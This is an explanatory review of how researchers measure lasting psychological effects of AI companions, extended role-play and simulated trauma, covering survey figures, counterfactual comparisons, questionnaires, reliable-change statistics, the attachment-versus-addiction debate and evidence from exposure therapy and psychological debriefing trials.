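# Measuring the lasting psychological effects of immersive and emotionally intense AI interactions

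## What counts as a lasting psychological effect

Many people now use chatbots built on large language models as friends, romantic partners, fictional characters and stand-ins for people they know. Some of these conversations are emotionally intense, and some users seek them out for that intensity. A lasting psychological effect is a change that remains after the experience ends. A person may be more or less lonely or anxious afterward, but it is difficult to tell whether the AI contributed to the change.

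### Three kinds of experience

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, describes a woman who broke down under stress before an exam, messaged her companion and felt at peace after it comforted her. Another participant saw a therapist twice a week and used the companion app Kindroid to get through meltdowns between appointments.

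In extended role-play, a user and a chatbot act out a story, often across many sessions, and the user may play someone else. One of the 22 participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) had grown up as the neglected daughter in a family that favored sons. She had the chatbot play such a mother and played the beloved son herself, to learn what unconditional support felt like. The chatbot's portrayal was unconvincing because the mother was also kind to the imaginary daughters, but the participant found a different kind of comfort in that. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines role-play on a far larger scale on Character.AI, a platform where users create and share chatbot characters. One that it lists, a "happy awkward family that gets in weird situations", has more than 35 million interactions.

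Simulated trauma is a frightening, violent or painful event that a person enacts with an AI or in virtual reality at their own request. In *Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2022), two women in the Netherlands confronted deepfakes of the men who had sexually abused them. Software made each deepfake by animating a photograph of the abuser, and a psychologist in another room spoke through it over a video call, with instructions to respond with empathy and take the blame. One of the women, called Jill in the paper, trembled and avoided eye contact at first. Later in the 90-minute session, she told the man on the screen that he was the loser. Afterwards she went back to the shop where he had assaulted her and was no longer afraid.

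In that case, AI supplied only the face, and therapists supervised throughout. People also stage such scenes alone. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, a graduate student built a chatbot of an "irritable" academic advisor to confront him, but it stayed too calm for the purpose. In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) surveyed 344 Character.AI users and placed 104 under a theme that combines compulsive sexual role-play with the re-enactment of trauma.

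### How many people use AI in these ways

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults in spring 2025 about using any AI for these purposes. They found that 33% had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% went to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to a product designed for companionship.

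Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 about AI companions, giving character-based platforms such as Replika as the example. Twenty percent had tried one. Of that group, nearly a third had done so only once or twice, and about 8%, or roughly 1.5% of the whole sample, used one daily. Among people who used any chatbot at least weekly, 14% used it at least occasionally for role-play and 31% for personal or emotional support.

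Both teams recruited through Prolific, an online panel of people who sign up for studies, which probably raised their figures. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

American figures vary even more. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Adults under 30 are about twice as likely to seek support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classifies 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but the center counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including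 amusing themselves. About 17% of that group, or just under 5% of adult internet users, had role-played situations they might face. For US teenagers, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites one survey in which 13% used generative AI for emotional support and another in which 52% regularly used AI for companionship. None of these surveys counted simulated trauma separately.

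### Four durations of effect

The woman with the exam felt relief, which is a mood during the session. Such moods are common and mostly pleasant, but they may be gone by the next morning. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 77% of companion users often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, while 16% often or sometimes felt worse.

Other effects last beyond the session but fade within days. Someone who has acted out a violent scene might sleep badly for two nights and then be fine. Follow-up measurements, taken after the exposure has ended, therefore have to come late enough for such reactions to pass, though how late is a matter of judgment. Van Minnen and colleagues measured their two patients one week after the deepfake session. The second patient, Meg, had dropped from 47 to 16 on a checklist of post-traumatic stress symptoms, where scores above 33 indicate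 the disorder. But Meg had also been in remission after an earlier course of intensive treatment, and six months later she had relapsed.

Some effects last only as long as use continues. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* felt more stable with her AI companion around and kept to her medication better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion improved in well-being relative to students without the app. Benefits like these can be worth having even if they never become permanent. For example, a man might be less lonely for three years because he talks to a chatbot every evening. But changes the company makes to the product could affect him, and nobody can tell from his scores during use how he would fare without it.

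The remaining kind of effect persists after use stops and may be good or bad. Jill's is an example if she can still walk into the shop years later. A respondent to Bhat's survey had once spent every waking hour on Character.AI and still craved it after almost half a year in a rehabilitation center. Single accounts like these can show what to look for, but not how often such effects occur or what caused them. This kind of effect has the least research. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* and found the strongest support for short-term symptom relief from therapeutic chatbots, which deliver structured mental-health programs. Evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness in the long term was still emerging.

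### The comparison with what would otherwise have happened

A psychological effect is lasting if, at a stated time after the exposure ended, a person still differs from how they would have been without it. Most of the difficulty is in estimating how they would have been, which researchers call the counterfactual.

Anna, an invented user, has just moved to a new city and scores 60 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100. She talks to an AI companion four evenings a week for five months and then stops. She rates her mood out of ten before and after each session, and each time it rises from about 4 to about 6. A month after the last session, her loneliness score is 50. If she hadn't used the companion, she would have spent some of those evenings with colleagues and neighbors, and her score would have been 40.

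| Measure | Anna's result | Apparent verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Session ratings | Mood up 2 points every time | Helpful |
| Retention (whether she keeps coming back) | Still using it in month five | Helpful |
| Loneliness before and after | Down from 60 to 50 | Helpful |
| Loneliness against the counterfactual | 50 instead of 40 | Harmful |

Session ratings miss the harm because it occurs outside the session, on evenings Anna would otherwise have spent with other people. Retention can even rise as a result of the harm, since a lonelier Anna has more reason to open the app. The before-and-after score misleads because people who have just moved tend to grow less lonely anyway, so the companion appears to have caused a recovery that it slowed down. The score can also make a helpful companion look harmful. If Anna had instead been recently widowed, her loneliness score might have risen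 from 60 to 65 with the companion and to 75 without it, and a before-and-after comparison would count the 5-point rise as harm.

Meg's 31-point drop deserves the same caution. Her clinicians offered her the deepfake session because she was struggling, and people at a low point often improve somewhat regardless of treatment. The drop is large and she credited the session for it, but we can't know how she would have done over that fortnight without it. *Deepfake perpetrator conversation for adults with sexual abuse-related posttraumatic stress disorder*, a 2026 protocol by ter Heide, Bicanic and colleagues, describes a test with ten patients that would partly address this problem. Each patient waits a randomly assigned 10, 15 or 20 days before the session and answers questions daily. If symptoms start to fall after the session regardless of the length of the wait, time alone is an unlikely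 explanation.

The answer also depends on the alternative. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking with a human stranger. In another study, texting daily with a companion relieved loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer, though the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand. So the same chatbot may help someone who would otherwise spend the evening on YouTube but leave Anna worse off.

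Nobody can observe how Anna would have fared without the companion, so researchers compare groups. In random assignment, chance decides who gets the AI, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to luck. The control group gets no AI or something else, and its later scores serve as an estimate of the counterfactual. Suppose 400 people like Anna take part, half of them with the companion, and at six months the groups average 50 and 40. Researchers often express such a difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average, to compare results from different scales. If the standard deviation here is 20 points, the 10-point difference is an effect of half a standard deviation.

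A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In this invented trial, it would run from about 6 to 14 points. With 20 people in each group, it would run from about −3 to 23, which is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. In a real trial with their UK sample, Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots tuned to seek a relationship lifted mood after conversations more than deliberately distant ones did. After four weeks, however, the difference in emotional health between the two was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. That interval is compatible with only a very small average difference between the two kinds of chatbot.

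### Why voluntary use makes measurement harder

Outside trials, people choose their own chatbots. When people return to an experience, it shows that it appeals to them, which is weak evidence that it does them good. Their choices also affect who gets surveyed. The finding that 77% felt better after talking to AI comes from a sample of recent users, which excluded anyone who tried it a year earlier, disliked it and quit.

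People who choose these experiences also differ beforehand from people who do not, a problem researchers call selection. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82% of companion users described only positive effects on themselves, while 25% of non-users described such relationships only positively. The non-users were judging something they had not tried and perhaps would not enjoy, so their answers do not show that they are missing out. Some of the users had turned to a chatbot after a death or a traumatic relationship. A survey that finds companion users lonelier than other people therefore cannot establish whether the chatbot made them lonely or they were already lonely when they started using it.

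The direction of selection varies with the type of AI interaction. Enock and Margetts found that men had 51% higher odds than other respondents of using chatbots for role-play but about 32% lower odds of using them for emotional support, and both uses were less common among older respondents. Researchers can correct for such differences when they have measured them, but datasets seldom record a recent bereavement or a talent for making friends. Recruitment can also skew a sample. Bhat recruited respondents from two Reddit forums, one of them for people trying to give up Character.AI, and 77% described a loss of control. Their responses are informative about what compulsive use feels like, but the 77% figure is close to useless as an estimate of how common it is.

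Some people also never clearly choose to seek emotional support from AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that such support often grows out of ordinary tasks on general-purpose assistants, which is consistent with the small share of UK users who had gone to a dedicated companion product. A man might ask a chatbot for help with a cover letter in March and be talking through his divorce with it by June. Because he never decided to start, researchers would have no obvious day on which to measure how lonely he was beforehand.

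## Measuring change in a person over months

To detect a lasting effect, researchers have to ask people the same questions before the exposure and again at set dates after it ends. For most outcomes, they can use short questionnaires that clinicians and survey teams already use. In their UK studies, Kirk and colleagues used four of these, totaling 23 questions, to measure loneliness, social connection, depression and anxiety, and well-being. No questionnaire on dependence on an AI is as well tested. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew on research into dependence between people to measure it in 981 ChatGPT users.

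### Questionnaires for eight outcomes

| Outcome | Instrument | What participants rate | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA-8 | How often they lack companionship, feel left out or have no one to turn to | 8 items, 1 (never) to 4 (often); total 8–32 |
| Social connection | Lubben-6 | How many relatives and friends they hear from monthly, can confide in and could ask for help | 6 items, 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more); total 0–30, with under 12 suggesting isolation |
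| Depression and anxiety | PHQ-4 | How often low mood, loss of interest, nerves or worry bothered them in the past two weeks | 4 items, 0–3; total 0–12 |
| Well-being | WHO-5 | How much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life | 5 items, 0–5; total multiplied by 4 to give 0–100 |
| Post-traumatic symptoms | PCL-5 | How much symptoms such as nightmares and avoidance bothered them in the past month | 20 items, 0–4; total 0–80, with about 31–33 suggesting the disorder |
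| Dissociation | Dissociative Experiences Scale | How much of the time they feel, for example, detached from their body or that the world is unreal | 28 items, 0–100%; average, with 30 or more usually prompting a fuller assessment |
| Emotional dependence | Scale used by Fang and colleagues | Whether they need the chatbot and feel distress when separated from it | Average of 1–5 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, loss of control and interference with daily life | 11 items, 1–4; total 11–44 |

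Researchers validated the first six instruments before today's chatbots existed, checking that the items measure what they are meant to measure and that scores stay stable when nothing has changed. The instruments remain sound measures of loneliness or low mood, but an AI companion can change what an answer means. One UCLA-8 item reads "I can find companionship when I want it." A man who talks to a chatbot every evening may agree, and his loneliness score will improve although he has met nobody new. Lubben-6 is less affected because it counts relatives and friends, provided the instructions tell people to leave the chatbot out. Fang and colleagues measured both loneliness and contact with people so that they could distinguish feeling isolated from being isolated.

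The PCL-5 raises a different difficulty because people answer it about a particular event, and a PTSD diagnosis requires real exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence, or to the threat of them. A woman who enacts an assault with a chatbot may have nightmares about the scene or about a real assault that it resembled. Her score won't show which unless the researchers specify the event. The Impact of Event Scale–Revised, with 22 items about the past seven days, is probably a better fit for a simulated scene because it isn't tied to the diagnostic definition. The Dissociative Experiences Scale has no fixed time window, so it is poorly suited to detecting change from one month to the next. One of its items is about becoming so absorbed in a film that one stops noticing the room, and people who enjoy role-play may often become that absorbed without harm.

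Researchers have built instruments to measure problematic use of AI. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) counts at least seven. Researchers tested the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, and another team tested a Turkish version on 391. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 20-item scale for Chinese students that covers uncontrollable use, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impacts. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* describes an eight-item scale with no clinical cut-off, so there is no established score at which a user has a problem.

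These scales have high internal consistency, meaning that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* reports values of 0.87 to 0.92 out of 1 for widely used scales. But a scale that asked the same question in eight different ways would also score very well. The same review calls for more evidence on whether the scales predict later outcomes and detect change, the properties a study lasting months needs most.

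### When a change is larger than measurement error

People give slightly different answers from one day to the next even when nothing in their lives has changed. The Reliable Change Index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax popularized in 1991, compares one person's change with the change that such error would produce:

RCI = (x₂ − x₁) / (SD · √(2(1 − r)))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the person's first and second scores, SD is the standard deviation of scores in a reference group, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error). The 2 accounts for error in both scores. If the standard deviation is 10 and the reliability is 0.9, the denominator is 10 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 4.47 points. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of unchanged people will have an index between −1.96 and 1.96. A change therefore has to exceed 1.96 × 4.47, or about 8.8 points, to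 count as reliable. Deterioration is a reliable change for the worse.

Anna, the invented companion user, saw her loneliness score fall from 60 to 50, which is not a reliable change by this test. Her scale had a standard deviation of 20, so with a reliability of 0.9 the score would have to change by about 17.5 points. A single person's score keeps the measurement error that largely cancels out in a group's average.

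The threshold also depends on which reliability estimate is used in the formula. Many papers report only internal consistency, which describes agreement between items on a single day. Using a correlation of only 0.7 between scores taken months apart in stable people would raise the threshold in the first example from 8.8 to about 15 points. On a very short questionnaire, the threshold can be a large part of the scale. With a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.8, someone would have to worsen by 4 of the 12 points on the PHQ-4. A person who starts at 9 or higher cannot worsen by that much, so the most distressed participants could never be counted as deteriorating.

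Even with the right threshold, about 2.5% of unchanged people will appear to deteriorate by chance, and another 2.5% will appear to improve. If none of 1,000 companion users had changed, about 25 would still be counted as harmed. If researchers measure people four times and count anyone who crosses the threshold even once, the false harm rate rises to at most 10%. Some people will also truly deteriorate for reasons unrelated to AI, such as losing a job.

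A deterioration rate means little without a comparison group. Suppose that over six months, 60 of 1,000 people randomly assigned to use a companion deteriorate, compared with 45 of 1,000 assigned to go without. The best estimate is that the companion caused a net 15 extra cases per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to 35, so even 2,000 participants would be too few to establish that the companion did any harm. Counting cases is still worthwhile because some people could in principle get worse while others improve, leaving an average effect near zero like the one Kirk and colleagues found after four weeks.

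### Behavior as a check on self-report

Questionnaire answers depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research on students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behavior in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Some students may not have recognized what they were doing. The definition of companionship-style behavior may also have been broad.

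Hours of use are easy to log but hard to interpret. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in how someone copes with distress. The content of the conversations is more informative, and Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) created a taxonomy for coding it in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and call it overreliance when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. The taxonomy lists 14 behaviors that may indicate overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. A harm counts only if it is linked to the AI, so coders record no harm when a user simply tells the chatbot they are miserable about work.

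Nguyen and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and at least one harm in 10.5%. The first figure is not a rate of dependence. The most widespread behavior was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which included asking a chatbot for a story about its "life as a spy". The behaviors were also very unevenly spread, with five histories containing about 61% of the user messages that the coders marked.

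Compulsive return, the behavior closest to addiction, appeared once, and coders agreed about it less than about any other behavior they could assess. The team also tried language models as automatic detectors. The models did well on 12 of the 14 behaviors, but the behaviors were far more common in the test sets than in ordinary chat. The models missed the one case of compulsive return and all five cases in which users dismissed the need to talk to other people. Users seldom type that they have come back against their will. Timestamps might reveal compulsive return, but only 63 donors supplied usable ones, and half of those histories covered about two and a half hours or less. The data can therefore show what overreliance looks like in conversation but very little about how it develops over months. The team also excluded 41 histories that consisted only of role-play, because a character's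 words may not express the user's own feelings, so the taxonomy is untested on one of the most intense forms of use.

Experience sampling tracks people's feelings outside the conversation by prompting them on their phones several times a day to answer a few questions about that moment. Five prompts a day for two weeks yield up to 70 readings per person, so the average is much steadier than a single questionnaire score. Because the readings are in order, they could also show, for example, that a participant is less lonely in the hour after talking to an AI companion but lonelier than usual the next morning. Frequent prompts are a burden, though. People skip them when they are busy or upset, and being asked about loneliness five times a day may make someone dwell on it. Researchers can reduce both problems by sampling in bursts, such as one week before the exposure and one week at each follow-up.

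Researchers can also test what participants will give up to keep using a companion. They might offer a user $20, then $50, then $100 to stop for a week, and record the lowest sum the user accepts. Kirk and colleagues also observed attachment through behavior, by ending their studies with a goodbye task. Such behavior is harder to fake than an answer on a form, but it doesn't distinguish dependence from ordinary value. For example, many people would want $100 to go without maps on their phone for a week, though few of them have an unhealthy dependence on maps.

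### Standards that shift during a study

A person's answers to a questionnaire can change because their standards have changed, even if their life hasn't. Psychologists call this response shift. After five months with an AI companion that replies within seconds at any hour, Anna may find her colleagues slow and distracted. If she now says she "often" lacks companionship instead of "sometimes", her loneliness score rises even though she sees the same people as often as before. Her score can also fall if she starts to count chatting with an AI as companionship.

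A control group accounts for shifts in participants' standards that would have happened anyway, but not for any shift the companion itself causes, because that shift occurs in only one group. At follow-up, some researchers also ask participants how lonely they were at the start, judged by how they see things now. The difference between this answer and the original one estimates the shift, although it also reflects forgetting. Another method is to have participants rate the loneliness of the same fictional person at each date. If they rate her as lonelier in June than in January, their standard has probably changed.

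Counts of concrete events, such as meals eaten with someone else, are less vulnerable because they leave less to judgment. Using more than one measure of an important outcome also makes sense, because two measures of loneliness disagreed in a year-long study of companion users. Some shifts may not be errors. If Anna has come to expect more from her friends and is unhappier with them as a result, that is arguably an effect of the companion too.

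### How follow-up dates decide what researchers can see

Suppose that people who give up an AI companion feel worse for ten days, recover by the end of the first month and see more of their friends by the sixth. A study with only one follow-up would correctly find harm at day 7, no effect at day 30 or a benefit at day 180.

Many studies end too early to measure whether effects last. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) surveyed 625 people once before and four times during a two-week period in which about half of them gave up AI. Those surveys can show how people fare without AI, but not whether any effects last once they resume using it. Kirk and colleagues used two schedules. People who had one session of 30 to 40 minutes answered the psychological questionnaires again five weeks later, after a month with no AI contact. People who talked to the AI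 daily for four weeks answered them in the final session. The first schedule tests whether a brief exposure has a lasting effect, while the second measures the effects of a long exposure before it ends. Neither measures how people are doing some time after a long exposure has ended, which matters most for companion users.

The first measurement can also come too late. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week, presumably because questions about needing a chatbot make little sense to someone who hasn't used one. The starting scores therefore include any dependence that formed during that week. Participants averaged 1.45 on the five-point dependence scale at this first measurement, so their scores could rise much further than they could fall.

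The period a questionnaire covers also matters. The standard PCL-5 asks about the past month, so someone who fills it in a week after a simulated assault is mostly describing the time before it. A version that asks about the past week would avoid this. A reasonable schedule for an intense experience might have follow-ups at two days, one week, and one, three and six months. The team would name the main date in advance so that nobody could pick the most striking result afterward. The later follow-ups are the most valuable, but they are also the hardest to complete because people drop out.

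### The dispute over "attachment" and "addiction"

Many of the newer scales have one of these words, or a similar one, in their names. In the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies demonstrate neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioral addiction. Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the reviewers instead see a wide spectrum of involvement. Their set of studies was not exhaustive. It covered work only up to 2025, and the team had to verify its sources afterward because the original screening records had not survived. The review shows that this evidence is insufficient, but it doesn't show that nobody is attached or addicted.

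In attachment theory, a bond has four functions. People want to stay near the other party, turn to them in distress (a safe haven), explore more confidently because of them (a secure base) and suffer when separated. The case for applying the term "attachment" to AI is strongest for the safe haven and for separation. The young woman whose companion calmed her before an exam was using it as a safe haven. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* gathers studies in which Replika users grieved after updates or mass deletions. Harvard D3 describes research in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. *Human-AI attachment* reports that some researchers consider attachment robust if a person seeks out the AI when upset, feels safe or comforted with it and is distressed without it.

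That last definition omits the secure base, which is the hardest function to demonstrate. It would take evidence that people attempt more in the rest of their lives because they can return to the AI. Grief at losing the AI is not enough, since viewers also grieve when a television series ends. In *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems*, Guler, Coskun and Baser also object to the claim that people's dealings with chatbots increasingly resemble attachment. When Waseda University announced an attachment scale adapted to AI, it cautioned that the findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI.

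Newer instruments measure the bond without assuming that it meets the classic definition. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a 20-item scale whose scores correlate at 0.54 with anxious attachment toward AI, so the two overlap but are clearly different. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) presents a companionship scale that was checked against related ratings, but not with a traditional test of whether it predicts outcomes. A strong bond need not be a bad sign. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 612 people in China for *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* and found that those more attached to a companion were less lonely and had higher well-being. It was a single survey, so it cannot show that attachment caused either.

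"Addiction" is the more consequential word because it implies a disorder. The usual criteria include losing control over the habit, neglecting the rest of life for it and continuing despite harm. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognizes an addiction to chatbots. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question the whole construct in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, and critics who share this view see too little evidence that users suffer real impairment.

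On the other side, Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose a behavioral addiction framework for intensive use, citing emerging clinical observations of vulnerable people. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes University of British Columbia research on people whose addictive patterns of use affect their daily lives. Defenders of the term "addiction" also argue that people will go without help if clinicians refuse to name their problem. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers, all modeled on one idol, and spent about two hours a day with them while his sleep and work suffered. He improved over ten days after he and his psychiatrist agreed to replace them with two sisterly characters. Despite the impairment, the case is weak support for calling his use an addiction,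 because he improved so quickly and without giving up the chatbot.

The scales cannot settle the matter, because most of them take their criteria from other addictions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. One team had taken seven items from a fast-food addiction scale. The review counted six studies that set out to examine emotional dependence. Only one of them used items mainly about emotional dependence, while four used items about addiction or compulsion. Vasiliu warns that this approach is circular, because answers to questions about withdrawal and loss of control will look like addiction whether or not there is one. He also cites surveys that classed 17% of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI, rising to 24% a semester later, and 33% of a group of Zimbabwean students as addicted. Those percentages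 cannot be compared, because the scales differ and there are no agreed cut-offs.

The critics have the stronger argument about the labels, at least on present evidence. Their argument does not apply to the individual problems, which researchers can measure without deciding what to call them. Vasiliu's provisional framework lists four: loss of control, impaired functioning, emotional reliance, and continued use despite known harm. A study that reports each one separately at each follow-up would be useful to both sides, whereas a single "addiction score" could rise because people had come to like the chatbot more.

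## What exposure therapy and trauma research show about delayed harm

For decades, clinicians have deliberately frightened patients to help them, and memory researchers frighten volunteers to study how upsetting images come back. Most of this work doesn't involve chatbots, but it shows what happens to some people weeks, months or years after they relive or watch something frightening, and how a session that seems helpful can turn out to be useless or harmful.

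### How exposure therapy works

A man who is terrified of dogs crosses the street whenever he sees one. The relief he feels keeps him doing it, so he never learns what would have happened if he had stayed. In exposure therapy, he practices staying near dogs. Psychologists long thought this worked mainly through habituation, in which fear wears off during a long enough encounter. Many now put more weight on new learning. The man still remembers dogs as dangerous, but he also forms a memory of them as safe, which usually overrides the old one with practice. On this account, he learns most when he expects to be bitten and isn't. His fear can also return in places where he has never practiced.

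A therapist first assesses what the man fears and whether he has other problems that need attention. They then agree on a series of steps, perhaps starting with photographs and ending with an hour in a park full of dogs, and he repeats each step until it becomes manageable. The therapist can slow down or stop if the man is overwhelmed. He may feel slightly worse at first, which is one reason to have more than one session.

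Virtual reality exposure therapy uses a simulated dog instead of a real one. Chang, Arifin and colleagues (2026), in *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder*, pooled 26 randomized trials with 1,649 participants. They included a treatment only if the exposure was repeated, structured and progressive. Patients improved substantially compared with control groups, many of which were on waiting lists. Their phobia symptoms were lower by 0.98 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.61 and post-traumatic symptoms by 0.51.

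Exposure therapy doesn't always require a therapist in the room. In one of the trials, 100 people with a fear of heights received either usual care or six half-hour sessions run entirely by an automated program. Another trial used a smartphone app for ten minutes a day. However, these programs treated specific fears in people researchers had assessed, and designers had planned the exposure in advance. A woman who asks a chatbot to play her violent ex-husband has no such plan. If the scene ends with her giving in to him again, it may confirm her fear.

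### Deterioration in virtual reality therapy

Few trials of psychological treatment have looked for patients who got worse. In *Deterioration rates in Virtual Reality Therapy*, Fernández-Álvarez, Rozental and colleagues (2018) found 36 eligible trials of virtual reality for anxiety and stress-related disorders. Only two had reported how many patients deteriorated. The researchers asked for the raw data from all 36 trials and obtained 15 datasets, covering 810 patients.

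| Group | Patients | Deteriorated by the end of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 348 | 14 (4.0%) |
| Other active treatment | 282 | 8 (2.8%) |
| Waiting list | 180 | 27 (15.0%) |

The cut-off explains much of the 15% rate on the waiting list, so that figure does not show that waiting is dangerous. To catch milder cases, the team counted anyone who worsened by at least 0.84 on the Reliable Change Index, instead of the usual 1.96. Measurement error alone would push about 20% of unchanged people past that lower threshold. A rate of 15% is therefore about what we would expect if people on the waiting list had, on average, stayed the same or improved a little. The rate with virtual reality is much lower because most treated patients improved, which moved them away from the threshold.

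The comparison with other treatments is less certain. The odds of deterioration were 1.68 times as high with virtual reality, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 4.33, so the data are compatible with odds somewhat lower or about four times as high. The percentages are also slightly too low, because they are shares of all 810 patients, including 76 who lacked a score from before or after treatment and so could not count as deteriorated. The 21 missing datasets might also have shown different results. In one social anxiety trial whose data were available, 5 of the 36 virtual reality patients deteriorated.

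The evidence on simulated trauma has more serious gaps. Only 33 of the virtual reality patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, and all the deterioration figures compare scores before treatment with scores at its end, so they cannot reveal harm that emerged later. The patients also had a diagnosis and followed a treatment manual. The results are good evidence that frightening simulations needn't leave many people worse off when clinicians use them as therapy. They are very weak evidence about the risk to someone using a chatbot alone without a treatment plan, which could be higher or negligible.

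### The rise of psychological debriefing

Psychological debriefing is a more worrying precedent. Soon after a traumatic event, a facilitator takes someone through what happened, what they thought and what they felt, then explains which reactions are normal and how to cope with them. The practice grew out of efforts to keep up soldiers' morale after combat and spread to civilian life in the 1980s. Recipients have included jurors from disturbing murder trials and train drivers who had seen people jump under their trains (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*). Some British police forces and some banks in Britain and Australia made it compulsory. Supporters assumed it would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and employers had another reason to offer it, since it might protect them from lawsuits.

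In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 133 adults at a burns unit in South Wales to a debriefing or to no intervention. An interviewer who did not know which group they were in saw 110 of them three and 13 months after the burn. At 13 months, 16 of the debriefed patients (26%) had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with four of those who had no intervention (9%).

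In his thesis on the same trial, *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, Bisson (2000) gives results for the 103 people who completed every stage. His figures at 13 months differ slightly from the published ones. The symptom scores, which run from 0 to 75, come from the Impact of Event Scale, an earlier version of the revised scale that suits simulated scenes.

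| Measure | Group | First days | 3 months | 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average symptom score | Debriefed (57) | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| Average symptom score | Not debriefed (46) | 15.4 | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Debriefed | – | 21% | 26% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Not debriefed | – | 15% | 11% |

The groups were unequal from the start, though. The debriefed patients had burns covering an average of 6.3% of their bodies, compared with 4.2% in the control group, and 25% of them had been in accidents that also injured other people, compared with 4% of the controls. After allowing for starting scores alone, Bisson found that the debriefed group still had significantly worse symptoms at 13 months. When he also allowed for burn size, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the starting score predicted the outcome far better than debriefing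 did. Some of the apparent harm, and possibly all of it, was probably due to chance differences between the randomly assigned groups.

### The road accident trial and its three-year follow-up

*A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of road traffic accidents* (Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues, 1996) reports a second British trial, which studied 106 people admitted to a hospital in Oxford after a crash. The intervention group had a debriefing of about an hour, usually within two days. Four months later, the team found no evidence that it had helped and some signs that it might have done harm.

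Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, reassessed 61 of the patients after three years. The debriefed group had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain, more trouble with money and poorer everyday functioning, and enjoyed traveling as passengers less. Their post-traumatic symptoms were not significantly worse on average, but the effect of debriefing depended on how many of these symptoms patients had in the first days. It made no difference to patients who had few. Patients who had many stayed ill if they were debriefed, while those who were not debriefed recovered until they resembled everyone else.

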